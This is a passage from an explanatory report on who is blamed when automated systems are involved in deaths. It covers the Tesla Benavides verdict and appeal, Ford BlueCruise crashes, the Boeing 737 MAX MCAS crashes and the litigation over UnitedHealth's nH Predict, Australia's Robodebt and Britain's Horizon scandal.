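| Punitive damages equal to Tesla's share | 42.57 | 42.57 | 85.14 |
| Same, with total harm cut to $69 million as Tesla asks | 22.77 | 22.77 | 45.54 |
| No punitive damages | 42.57 | 0 | 42.57 |
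| Tesla not liable | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each percentage point of fault that moves from McGee to Tesla adds $1.29 million to the compensation the company owes. If Tesla is right about the cap, each point also raises the limit on punitive damages by $3.87 million, so it could cost the company up to $5.16 million in total.

### The appeal

Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in a decision made public on 20 February 2026. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it, Insurance Journal reported. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Alabama and Georgia.

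On 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of those three states filed a brief supporting Tesla. They asked the court to rule for Tesla or order a new trial, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. They argued mainly that excessive punitive damages deter useful innovation. Electrek, whose coverage is openly critical of Tesla, notes that about three weeks earlier the Florida attorney general's fundraising committee had accepted $25,000 from a committee tied to one of Tesla's lobbying firms. The firm has many other clients, and nobody has shown that the donation was connected to Tesla.

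The U.S. Chamber of Commerce makes the innovation argument in more detail, saying that companies will stop adding safety features if adding one obliges them to add several more. The argument has some merit, but a carmaker can also reduce its exposure to liability by restricting where drivers can use a feature, as Cadillac did.

The objections to the punitive damages look stronger than the objections to liability. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or of gross negligence, which its courts compare to criminal manslaughter, and Tesla can point to its compliance with industry standards. It can also point to the closely related case of Jeremy Banner, who died in Delray Beach, Florida, eight weeks before the Key Largo crash, when his Model 3 went under a truck while on Autopilot. The contributing factors listed by the NTSB included Autopilot's design, which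 let Banner disengage from driving, and Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for. But in February 2025 a Florida appeals court barred punitive damages in his widow's lawsuit, ruling that she had not shown that Tesla likely knew the feature would cause death or great bodily injury (Capriel, 2025, *Tesla Wins Punitive Damages Appeal In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*). Tesla says the evidence in the two cases is materially identical.

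The appeal is still pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), which has no entries after the July briefs.

### Two crashes with Ford's BlueCruise

Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways while a camera checks whether they are looking at the road. The highway limit and the camera are two of the features that the Benavides plaintiffs wanted. Three people still died in two crashes involving BlueCruise, eight days apart. The NTSB adopted its findings on both crashes on 31 March 2026.

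In San Antonio, Texas, on the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at about 75 mph hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of an interstate, and the Honda's driver died. In Philadelphia, early on 3 March, another Mach-E was travelling at about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone when it hit a stationary Hyundai and pushed it into a Toyota. The drivers of the Hyundai and the Toyota died. In both crashes, the car ahead of the Ford had just swerved out of the way, but neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered.

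The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) contains the two statements of cause. They begin almost identically, with the driver's failure to respond to what was ahead, but differ after that.

| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Why the driver failed to respond | Distraction, likely by the navigation system, stemming from overreliance on the automation and disengagement from driving | Impairment by alcohol, perhaps worsened by cannabis, and distraction, likely by a phone, stemming from overreliance on the automation and misuse of it |
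| Contributing factor involving Ford | The automation, including the emergency brake, was unable to detect and respond to the stationary car | Ford integrated its speed management poorly with the automation, which permitted excessive speed |
| Other contributing factor | The Honda's position, possibly due to its driver's impairment | Driving about 27 mph over the limit |

The NTSB accused the driver of "misuse" and criticised Ford as a company only in its Philadelphia statement. It objected to Ford's choice to let drivers set the cruise control up to 20 mph above the speed limit and use hands-free mode in work zones. The San Antonio statement mentions a limitation of the car, and the NTSB found that both situations were probably beyond what Ford's collision avoidance systems could handle at the time.

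Neither probable cause statement mentions the driver-monitoring camera, although the NTSB found serious faults in how Ford used it. A brief glance at the road reset the distraction timer, so the San Antonio driver could keep looking away. The system also couldn't tell whether a driver was watching the road or a phone held up in front of it, which would have let the Philadelphia driver use her phone without setting off an alert. In the Mountain View crash, the NTSB listed weak driver monitoring as a contributing factor. In the Ford cases it appears only in the findings, so anyone who reads just the probable causes will miss much of the case against Ford.

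Ford tells owners that BlueCruise does not replace their attention. According to NHTSA, Ford also designed the system to ignore some stationary objects at 62 mph and above so that it would not brake for false alarms, the same trade-off Tesla described in Benavides. Several of the NTSB's findings help Ford. Both drivers had enough opportunity to see and avoid the hazard, the cars' mechanical condition played no part, and the federal government had given carmakers no guidance on designing such systems.

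The NTSB asked Ford to improve the camera's alerts, keep emergency braking enabled whenever BlueCruise is running, and restrict speeding. Its chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, said in a news release, "We cannot take a 'hands off' approach to hands-free driving technology" (NTSB, 2026). Pennsylvania prosecutors charged the Philadelphia driver with homicide by vehicle while driving under the influence.

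### What "engaged" means

In June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman who lived there. The driver said Autopilot was on. The woman's family sued both the driver and Tesla, alleging that the driver assistance was defective (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). The NTSB's preliminary report then found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which "overrode" Autopilot (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*).

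The driver's claim that Autopilot was engaged and Tesla's claim that the driver was in control could both be true. Autopilot consists of a steering function and a cruise control that manages speed. A driver who presses the accelerator takes over the speed, and the cruise control stops braking for traffic, but the steering function can stay on.

This was also a central dispute in Benavides. News reports say that McGee crashed with Autopilot engaged. Tesla says that for at least the last 20 seconds before the crash, he had his foot on the accelerator and his hands on the wheel, and "was driving the car".

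When a driver overrides the system, attention shifts to the driver because the car is supposed to obey. How much the override should matter depends on when the missing safeguard would have worked. It is a good answer to the complaint that the car should have braked in the last few seconds, but not to a complaint about geofencing, which would have stopped McGee from turning on Autopilot on that road. The Katy family may face a harder task if the driver floored the accelerator by mistake, since people did that long before Autopilot existed. The family might argue that the car should have recognised the error, as some cars can. The NTSB has not yet named a probable cause.

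The opposite problem arises when the system switches itself off just before a crash. In 2022 NHTSA examined 16 crashes in which Teslas had hit stationary emergency vehicles and similar obstacles, and found that Autopilot had switched off, on average, less than a second before impact. The system was technically off when many of those cars hit something, but no driver could have done much in the time left. Tesla's safety statistics therefore count a crash if Autopilot was on at any point in the last five seconds, and federal reporting rules use 30 seconds. A longer window includes more of these late handovers, but also crashes where the driver took over in good time and then made a separate mistake.

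Investigators can work out who was at fault only if they have the car's data, which the carmaker usually controls. The NTSB found that no federal rule requires cars to record what their partial automation was doing before a crash. A driver who says the car was on Autopilot and a carmaker that says the driver overrode it both have an obvious interest in saying so.

### The cases that never reach a jury

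In 2026, Tesla settled at least two more lawsuits over deaths. The first involved Full Self-Driving, a more capable system that also handles turns and traffic lights but still requires the driver to supervise it. A Tesla using it killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2023, and the company settled in June (Chen, 2026, *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*). The crash had led NHTSA to open a defect investigation (Claims Journal, 2026, *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving*). That investigation, into how the system handles poor visibility, now covers 3.2 million vehicles.

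The second settlement, in September, concerned Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, aged 31. His Model S hit a parked fire truck at 70 mph on a California freeway on 18 February 2023, killing him and seriously injuring his brother. According to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*, the plaintiffs said that Tesla's advertising had convinced Mendoza Martinez that the car "would drive itself", while Tesla said that he had ignored warnings in the manual and in the car. The judge, Vince Chhabria, had called the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading" and ruled that the plaintiffs could sue over statements by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, including one that the system was "probably better" than a human driver. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*, points out that the settlement spared Tesla a jury trial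 over Musk's claims.

The terms of the Mendoza settlement are confidential, so the public doesn't know how much Tesla paid. The settlement also means the public will never learn how a jury would have divided the fault between Mendoza and Tesla, or what Musk and Tesla's engineers would have said under cross-examination. The complaint and the judge's rulings remain public, but they show only what the family alleged and what a jury could have been allowed to consider. Tesla had already settled with Walter Huang's family in 2024, shortly before a trial over the Mountain View crash.

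A company may settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial. But settlements make the verdicts a poor guide to how responsible Tesla has been overall. The verdicts will understate its responsibility if it tends to settle the cases it is most likely to lose, though they could overstate it if plaintiffs with weak evidence drop their claims or take small sums. There are too few other verdicts to say whether the 33% of the blame that the Benavides jury assigned to Tesla is typical.

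## Why did blame for the Boeing 737 MAX crashes move from the pilots to Boeing?

In most of the car crashes described so far, the person at the wheel got most of the blame. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in 2017, blame moved from the pilots to the manufacturer. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. The usual total of 346 deaths excludes an Indonesian diver who died recovering bodies. In both crashes, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading. Boeing at first emphasised what the pilots should have done. *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (Finn, August 2026) reported that the company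 had admitted in open court that it was 100% responsible for the Ethiopian crash.

### How MCAS worked

The MAX is an update of a 1960s design. Boeing gave it larger engines and mounted them further forward and higher, which made the nose tend to rise in some conditions. If the nose rises too far, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air (the angle of attack) becomes too large and the plane stalls. Boeing added MCAS to make the MAX handle like the previous 737. MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted.

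1. A sensor on the side of the plane measured the angle of attack. There was one on each side, but MCAS relied on a single sensor.
2. If the reading was too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, for up to 10 seconds to push the nose down.
3. The pilots could stop and reverse this movement with electric switches.
4. Five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS could start again.
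5. To end the cycle, the pilots had to flip two cutout switches, which cut the electric power to the stabilizer, and then adjust it by turning a wheel by hand.

The fullest evidence on the design comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it, and its language is often harsh, but it relies heavily on Boeing's emails and test records. In June 2016, a Boeing engineer asked whether repeated MCAS activation was a safety issue. A colleague didn't think it was, but noted that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", meaning the stabilizer would be far out of position. This happened to the Lion Air crew, who fought MCAS more than 20 times.

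Three months before that exchange, Boeing had given MCAS more power to move the stabilizer at low speeds, but it did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who approved the change, later told committee staff he hadn't known that MCAS used only one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

Within hours of that approval, Boeing asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request, but Boeing had a clear reason to play down MCAS. According to minutes of a 2013 meeting, presenting MCAS as a new function might mean more certification work and more training. Boeing had also promised Southwest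 Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator training for pilots switching to the MAX. Southwest had 200 planes on order and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing $200 million to nearly $400 million.

Most crews also lacked an alert described in their manual, which was supposed to appear when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. The alert worked only on planes whose airline had bought an optional display, fewer than 20% of the fleet. Boeing discovered this in August 2017, planned to fix it in 2020, and told neither the airlines nor the FAA until after the Lion Air crash.

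### The four-second assumption

When engineers assess how dangerous a failure is, they consider what the pilots can do about it. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond to an unexpected stabilizer movement within four seconds. On that assumption, a false MCAS activation was manageable, and it seemed acceptable for the system to depend on one sensor.

Boeing had evidence against the assumption. In a simulator in 2012, one of its own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and described the result as "catastrophic". One session cannot show how long pilots usually take, but it was a good reason to test more pilots. Boeing recorded the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four Boeing employees authorised to act on the FAA's behalf knew about it. The rules did not require them to tell the agency, and the committee found no evidence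 that any of them did.

A real failure was also more confusing than Boeing had assumed. A false angle-of-attack reading could trigger the stall warning, which shakes the control column, along with alerts about airspeed and altitude. None of these indicated a problem with the stabilizer. In September 2019 the NTSB criticised Boeing for not considering these combined effects.

The four-second figure was originally a prediction of what pilots would do, but after a crash it could serve as a standard for what they should have done. If the crew failed to meet it, the pilots had departed from the norm, while the plane had behaved as certified. Elish found the same pattern in the certification of autopilots when she studied Air France Flight 447. Hitchcock and Knobe's account of causal selection implies that people will tend to name the pilots as the cause of such a crash, even if the prediction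 was always unrealistic.

The pilots' response did make a difference. On the Lion Air plane's previous flight, the evening before the crash, MCAS activated because of the same faulty sensor. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat recognised the problem and told the crew to use the cutout switches, and they landed safely. Boeing could cite that flight as proof that the existing procedure worked, but the off-duty pilot was a third pilot who didn't have to fly the plane while working out the problem.

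### From the pilots to the design

Eight days after the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin directing crews to the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer. The bulletin described what MCAS did but did not name the system. The FAA issued a similar directive the next day, after deleting a reference to MCAS from its draft. Boeing explained the system to airlines on 10 November, after they asked about it.

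Early suspicion also fell on the plane's maintenance. In late November, Indonesian investigators said the plane had been "no longer airworthy" and should not have kept flying, DW reported. The flight data recorder had already shown that the automatic system repeatedly pushed the nose down, but an investigator said it was too early to tell whether this had contributed to the crash.

The FAA privately considered the design more dangerous than its public advice suggested. In December 2018 it estimated that, without a fix to MCAS, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing over 2,900 people. In making that estimate, the FAA treated pilots' failure to cope as a predictable result of the design. It still let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the Ethiopian plane crashed three months later.

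The second crash made bad maintenance a much less convincing explanation. The Ethiopian plane had no known technical problems, and American pilots had praised the airline's training. China grounded the MAX the day after the crash, and the FAA followed on 13 March. Even so, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said in April that the pilots had not "completely" followed procedures, and FAA officials made similar criticisms in May.

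Dan Carey, president of the American Airlines pilots' union, rejected some critics' suggestion that better-trained American crews would have coped, telling Congress that it was presumptuous and unsupported. Both Lion Air pilots had over 4,000 hours on 737s, and the Ethiopian captain had over 5,500, although his first officer had only 207. Chesley Sullenberger, who had landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, testified that the chain of events began years before the crashes, when Boeing decided to update an old design.

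Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee published its final report on the Lion Air crash on 25 October 2019. The report listed nine contributing factors, which fall into five groups.

| Where the problem arose | Contributing factors |
|---|---|
| Design and certification | Wrong assumptions about how pilots would respond; approval of a single sensor on the basis of those assumptions; MCAS's vulnerability to a false reading from that sensor |
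| Information for crews | No guidance on MCAS in manuals or training; the sensor disagreement alert did not work |
| Repair and installation | A repair firm miscalibrated the replacement sensor; mechanics did not detect this when they installed it |
| Previous flight | The crew did not record the shaking control column or their use of the runaway stabilizer procedure |
| Accident flight | The crew did not manage the alerts, the repeated MCAS activations and their own workload effectively |

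The Indonesian investigators did not rank these factors. They defined a contributing factor as something whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe (World of Aviation reprinted part of the definition). This standard is easier to meet than the but-for test, so the investigators could list many factors without implying that any one party was mainly responsible.

Journalists then chose different items from the list. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, described Boeing as the catalyst for the events that led to the crash, while AVweb's *Lion Air* (2019) described a chain of faulty design, poor pilot performance and maintenance oversights. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) named the design and the pilots in its headline, and also reported that the FAA had revoked the certificate of Xtra Aerospace, the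 Florida firm that miscalibrated the sensor.

A year later, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure held Boeing and the FAA responsible. Both said the certification had complied with the rules, and a draft FAA review had agreed. The committee disputed only part of this, but argued that if a compliant plane could crash twice in less than five months, the rules themselves were at fault.

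### The dispute over the Ethiopian report

Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau published its final report on 23 December 2022, and American and French investigators objected to it. One disagreement was about why the sensor gave false readings. The bureau concluded that electrical faults dating from the plane's production had made the sensor's heater fail. According to the NTSB (2023), part of the sensor had broken off after hitting a foreign object, most likely a bird, and the bureau left out the evidence for this. An electrical fault from production would mean Boeing had also made a manufacturing error, whereas nobody is to blame for a bird strike. But a safe design has to tolerate either, and the NTSB agreed with the bureau about the role of MCAS.

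The more important disagreement was about the crew. The NTSB (2022) complained that the investigation had paid too little attention to human performance, and took what it called the "unusual step" of publishing its comments itself after the Ethiopian bureau left them out of the report. The French agency, the BEA, raised similar objections. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, some participants in the investigation thought the pilots' performance had played an even greater role than the design. John Lauber, a former NTSB member quoted in AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, said the Ethiopian bureau should have explored why the crew "failed to take meaningful action".

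The crew made mistakes, leaving the engines at takeoff power and letting the plane exceed its maximum speed. But they also used the cutout switches, as Boeing's bulletin instructed. At that speed, the air pressed so hard on the stabilizer that they could not turn the trim wheel by hand. After the electric power came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down a final time.

Each country's investigators may have had a reason to favour one side. The Ethiopian government owns Ethiopian Airlines, and the NTSB represented the United States, where Boeing built the plane. The French objection is harder to dismiss as self-interest, because France is home to Boeing's main rival, Airbus.

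The NTSB also called it misleading to say that crews lacked information about MCAS, because Boeing had sent that information to all operators four months before the Ethiopian crash. This is a fair correction, but reading about a failure doesn't give pilots practice in responding to it. The captain had reportedly never trained on the airline's MAX simulator, which would be more the airline's failing than his. The American and French objections are therefore good reasons to study crew training, but they don't show that the pilots, rather than MCAS, were the main cause.

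### Boeing in the criminal courts

In January 2021 the US Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States by deceiving the FAA officials who decided what training pilots needed. The department signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which it would drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept to the terms. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion: about $1.77 billion to airlines, $500 million to the victims' families and a fine of $243.6 million. Because the charge concerned deception, prosecutors did not have to prove that Boeing had caused any deaths.

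Prosecutors charged only one individual, Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the 737, who had asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the manual. He had also worked hard to prevent simulator training. When colleagues raised the possibility in 2017, he wrote that "Boeing will not allow that to happen". His lawyers argued that he was a scapegoat and that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the redesign. A conviction might have made him a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for Boeing, but a Texas jury acquitted him of fraud in March 2022. The verdict means only that the jurors had a reasonable doubt about his guilt, and it did not clear the company.

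The clearest judicial statement about causation came in October 2022, when Judge Reed O'Connor ruled that the families were legally victims of Boeing's crime, a status they needed to challenge Boeing's deferred prosecution agreement. He found that the 346 people would not have died without the conspiracy. He reasoned that if Boeing had been honest, the FAA would have required more training, and pilots in Indonesia and Ethiopia would have received it and been able to handle MCAS.

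This argument has three steps, each of them uncertain. If each were 80% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all three were true would be only 51%, barely enough for a civil court. The argument also changes the significance of the pilots' mistakes, because the more a crew's response mattered, the more harm Boeing did by depriving pilots of training. The pilots' failure to cope was neither deliberate nor reckless, so it would not normally break the legal chain of causation.

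In May 2024 the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, four months after a panel blew off another MAX in flight. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the deal that December. He objected that it limited the court's role in choosing and supervising an independent monitor, and that it required the government to consider diversity in the choice. In May 2025 the two sides agreed instead that Boeing would avoid prosecution and commit about $1.1 billion to a fine, further compensation for the families and safety improvements.

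O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025. Wicho (2025) explained in *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio* that the judge had to grant the government's request despite disagreeing with it, and that Boeing had probably escaped a trial for good. Boeing therefore has no criminal conviction over the crashes, although it admitted to the facts behind the charge in 2021.

### What 100% responsibility means

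Boeing accepted civil liability for the Ethiopian crash in November 2021. It admitted that the plane had an unsafe condition that was a proximate cause of the families' losses, and the families gave up their claims for punitive damages. Most of the families from both crashes have settled, and the few trials over the Ethiopian crash have been about how much Boeing owes.

The first jury awarded more than $28 million in November 2025 to the family of Shikha Garg, a United Nations consultant. In August 2026 the family of Mick Ryan, an Irish-born United Nations employee, became the third to take a claim to a federal jury (Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial*), which awarded them $29 million (CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim’s family* (2026)). Finn reported that Ryan's widow, Naoise Connolly Ryan, heard Boeing admit full responsibility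 in court for the first time.

The 100% figure is a legal concession, not the result of weighing the design against the crew's mistakes or the bird. By conceding, Boeing avoided the risk of punitive damages in the Ethiopian cases. Such damages made up over 80% of what the Benavides jury ordered Tesla to pay. Boeing also avoided a trial over fault, in which the families' lawyers could have questioned its executives about the internal emails.

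### Why the blame moved

The second crash did the most to change people's minds. After the Lion Air crash, people could also blame a badly repaired sensor, an incomplete logbook or an airline with a poor safety record. The Ethiopian crash involved a different airline, crew and maintenance history, but the same software, MCAS, and the same kind of false sensor reading. MCAS followed fixed rules, so investigators could show that it had behaved the same way both times. Uber's test car killed only one person, and Uber suspended its testing afterwards, so there was no second fatal crash to compare it with. Tesla's Autopilot has been involved in many more crashes than MCAS, but the drivers were often on their phones or drunk, so people could explain each crash by what the driver did.

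Investigators also had independent access to good evidence. Airliners carry recorders that log the pilots' actions separately from the automation's. The ATSB helped Indonesia read the Lion Air recorders, and Ethiopia sent the recorders from its crash to the BEA in Paris to keep the analysis independent of the plane's American manufacturer, AviationPros reported. The NTSB also had detailed recordings of the Tempe crash, so a lack of data does not explain why only Vasquez faced charges. Data was a bigger problem in the Tesla cases, where the carmaker often controlled it.

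Flight recorders cannot show what a manufacturer knew, so the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure sent 12 letters requesting records, collected an estimated 600,000 pages and conducted about two dozen interviews. Whistleblowers also supplied information. Without this material, the public might never have learned about the 10-second simulator test or Boeing's effort to avoid pilot training. No congressional inquiry on that scale followed the Tempe crash, and the county attorney cleared Uber before the NTSB finished its investigation. Plaintiffs suing Tesla can demand internal documents, but a settlement can keep many of them from the public.

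The dead pilots also had influential defenders. Carey's union represented 15,000 pilots who had an interest in knowing what their planes might do, and Sullenberger was probably the best-known airline pilot in the world. Vasquez's defenders were her lawyers, and she had already agreed to plead guilty when they told the court that Uber should share the blame.

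## Can a death be traced to an algorithm that denied care or benefits?

A death after a denial of medical care or benefits is much harder to trace to software than the deaths in the 737 MAX crashes, where people died within minutes of the software's error and recorders logged each step. The person was often already old, ill or poor, and might have died anyway. Weeks or months may pass between the decision and the death. An employee usually signs the decision, so the organisation can say that the software only advised. The death certificate lists a disease or suicide, and no safety board investigates earlier causes.

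Anyone who blames the software for a death has to answer two but-for questions: would the organisation have approved the care or money without it, and would the person then have lived? A prominent American lawsuit over such a system is almost entirely about the first question.

### What nH Predict does

UnitedHealth Group sells Medicare Advantage plans, a private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people. Its subsidiary naviHealth, which manages the nursing and therapy that patients need after leaving hospital, uses a program called nH Predict. In November 2023, patients and bereaved families sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in a proposed class action, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*.

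According to the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients, then estimates how long the patient will need care and sets a target discharge date. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) adds that the program estimates how much function the patient will regain, how much help they will need at home and whether they might have to return to hospital.

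The two sides disagree about how the prediction is used. The plaintiffs allege that managers told staff to keep nursing home stays within 1% of the predicted length, and disciplined or fired those who didn't. On a 20-day stay, 1% is about five hours, so such a target would leave almost no room for a treating doctor's opinion. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* attributes the allegation to an investigation by the health news site STAT, which cited internal documents. The company has said it uses the tool only as "a guide".

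In its 2026 memorandum, UnitedHealth says that naviHealth's roughly 2,000 care coordinators, who include nurses and physical therapists, can approve care, but only its 122 or so physicians can deny it. The company says the physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. The coordinators use the program to plan discharges and to help choose when to review whether a patient still qualifies.

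Even on that account, the program could affect who loses coverage and when. If a short predicted stay leads to an early review, a physician who never sees the prediction may end coverage sooner than they otherwise would have. The prediction would then be a but-for cause of the early denial. Most people would still name the physician as the cause, because Hart and Honoré's principle of choice gives special weight to a deliberate human decision.

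nH Predict may have played no part in some of the plaintiffs' cases. In November 2023, UnitedHealth refused to authorise nursing care for Darlene Buckner after a triple heart bypass, but the company says its coordinators had stopped using the program for advance authorisations in May of that year.

### The alleged 90% error rate

The plaintiffs say nH Predict has a 90% error rate, because patients who appeal win more than 90% of the time. They put the figure for advance authorisations at over 80%. UnitedHealth denies that either figure applies to its own decisions and says the 90% figure seems to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market.

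Even if the 90% figure is right, it covers only denials that patients appealed, so it isn't an error rate for all denials. The plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Those with the strongest cases are probably the most likely to do so. Together, the two figures would mean that appeals had exposed mistakes in 0.18% of denials (0.9 × 0.2%). They don't show how many of the 99.8% that weren't appealed were wrong. The 0.2% is also doubtful, because it comes from a study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, which are a different kind of insurance.

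A Senate investigation provides better evidence of a change in denials. It found in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care had more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026). However, UnitedHealth brought in naviHealth's staff and procedures at the same time as the software, so this comparison can't show how much of the increase nH Predict caused.

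### The deaths in the complaint

The case is named after Gene Lokken, but his death is one of the hardest to attribute to a denial. He was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. He entered a nursing facility as a hospice patient, then improved enough to start physical therapy. UnitedHealth stopped paying on 20 July 2022, and his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month to keep him there until he died on 17 July 2023. Because he stayed in the facility, it is difficult to argue that he died for lack of care.

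After a denial, Jackie Martin went home and died three days later. The timing suggests a link, but to confirm it a doctor would need to know what killed him and whether nursing staff could have prevented it. Carol Clemens went home on 3 January 2024, unable to walk without help. She fell three days later, and by 9 January she was in an emergency room with a severe brain bleed. Hers is the clearest of the three cases, because preventing falls is part of a nursing facility's job. She survived the bleed but has since died.

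By September 2026, at least five of the eight patients whose care is at issue in the amended complaint had died. Many elderly people die in the years after a serious fall or a stroke, even with the best care, so five deaths among eight patients chosen by lawyers can't show whether denials led to more deaths.

### A lawsuit about who made the decision

None of the plaintiffs' seven claims was for wrongful death, and Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of them in February 2025. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) explains that the Medicare Act overrides state-law claims that regulate the same subjects as federal Medicare standards, as a claim would if it required the court to decide whether a denial was reasonable. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith survived because the court could decide them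 by reading documents in which UnitedHealth told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about their care.

The case now depends on whether UnitedHealth kept that promise by having its clinical staff make the decisions. The court could rule for either side without deciding whether a denial had harmed or killed anyone.

The deaths did affect one procedural ruling. Medicare patients normally have to complete a four-stage appeal before suing, and none of the plaintiffs had. Tunheim waived the requirement, partly because the complaint described patients who went without care and then got worse or died, harm that a later payment could not undo. A judge has to treat a complaint's factual allegations as true at that stage, so he made no finding about what had caused any death.

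On 9 March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents going back to January 2017. They cover the purpose and use of nH Predict, the savings UnitedHealth expected from buying naviHealth, government investigations, and how the company evaluated and disciplined the staff who recommend care. UnitedHealth must also identify the staff involved in denials for 300 members of the proposed class, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The company does not have to produce the program's source code, data or rules, which the court considered irrelevant to a contract claim. The plaintiffs may therefore learn much more about how closely staff followed the predictions than about whether the predictions were accurate.

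By August 2026 the two sides were arguing about insurance prices. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) asked to add a defence under the "filed rate" doctrine, which bars lawsuits that challenge prices a regulator has approved. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) says that one measure of damages is the "price premium", the amount members overpaid for plans that did not review claims as promised. The alternative measure is compensation for the breach of contract. Under the price premium measure, a member who recovered and the estate of one who died could receive the same amount.

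When UnitedHealth filed its August motion, nobody had been deposed and the trial was more than 18 months away. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) allowed the new defence on 1 September. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed three days later, denies the allegations about nH Predict and says the company lacks the knowledge to confirm when and where Lokken died.

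### What official inquiries have said

Public inquiries can consider broader questions than a court hearing a contract case, but they have been more willing to say who ran a harmful system badly than to say that the system caused a particular person's death.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used tax records to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. It spread a person's annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Somebody who earned A$26,000 in six months and then lost their job would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those in which they had correctly reported no income. The government then demanded repayment unless the person could prove the calculation wrong.

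The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme heard from the mothers of two young men, Rhys Cauzzo and Jarrad Madgwick, who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. In its July 2023 report, the commission treated their deaths as part of the harm the scheme did and judged that there had been others, but did not try to count them. It blamed the policy and the ministers and senior officials who introduced or defended it. The software had done the arithmetic correctly, and the fault was the decision to treat a person's average income as evidence of a debt.

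A much larger number had circulated since 2019, when the government told the Australian Senate that about 2,030 people had died after receiving a Robodebt notice between July 2016 and October 2018. That figure included deaths from every cause, and some of those people would have died anyway. Estimating how many deaths the scheme caused would also require the death rate of similar people who received no notice.

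In Britain, the Post Office's Horizon accounting software showed false shortfalls at local branches, and more than 900 people were convicted as a result. The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report, published in July 2025, recorded 13 suicides that families attributed to these shortfalls. Six of the dead were former postmasters. The chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, wrote that he could not definitively find a causal link in all 13 cases, but did not rule one out as a real possibility. He was firmer about the Post Office, and placed the blame mainly on its people rather than the software. He found that senior employees knew, or should have known, that Horizon could make errors while the organisation maintained that its data was always accurate.

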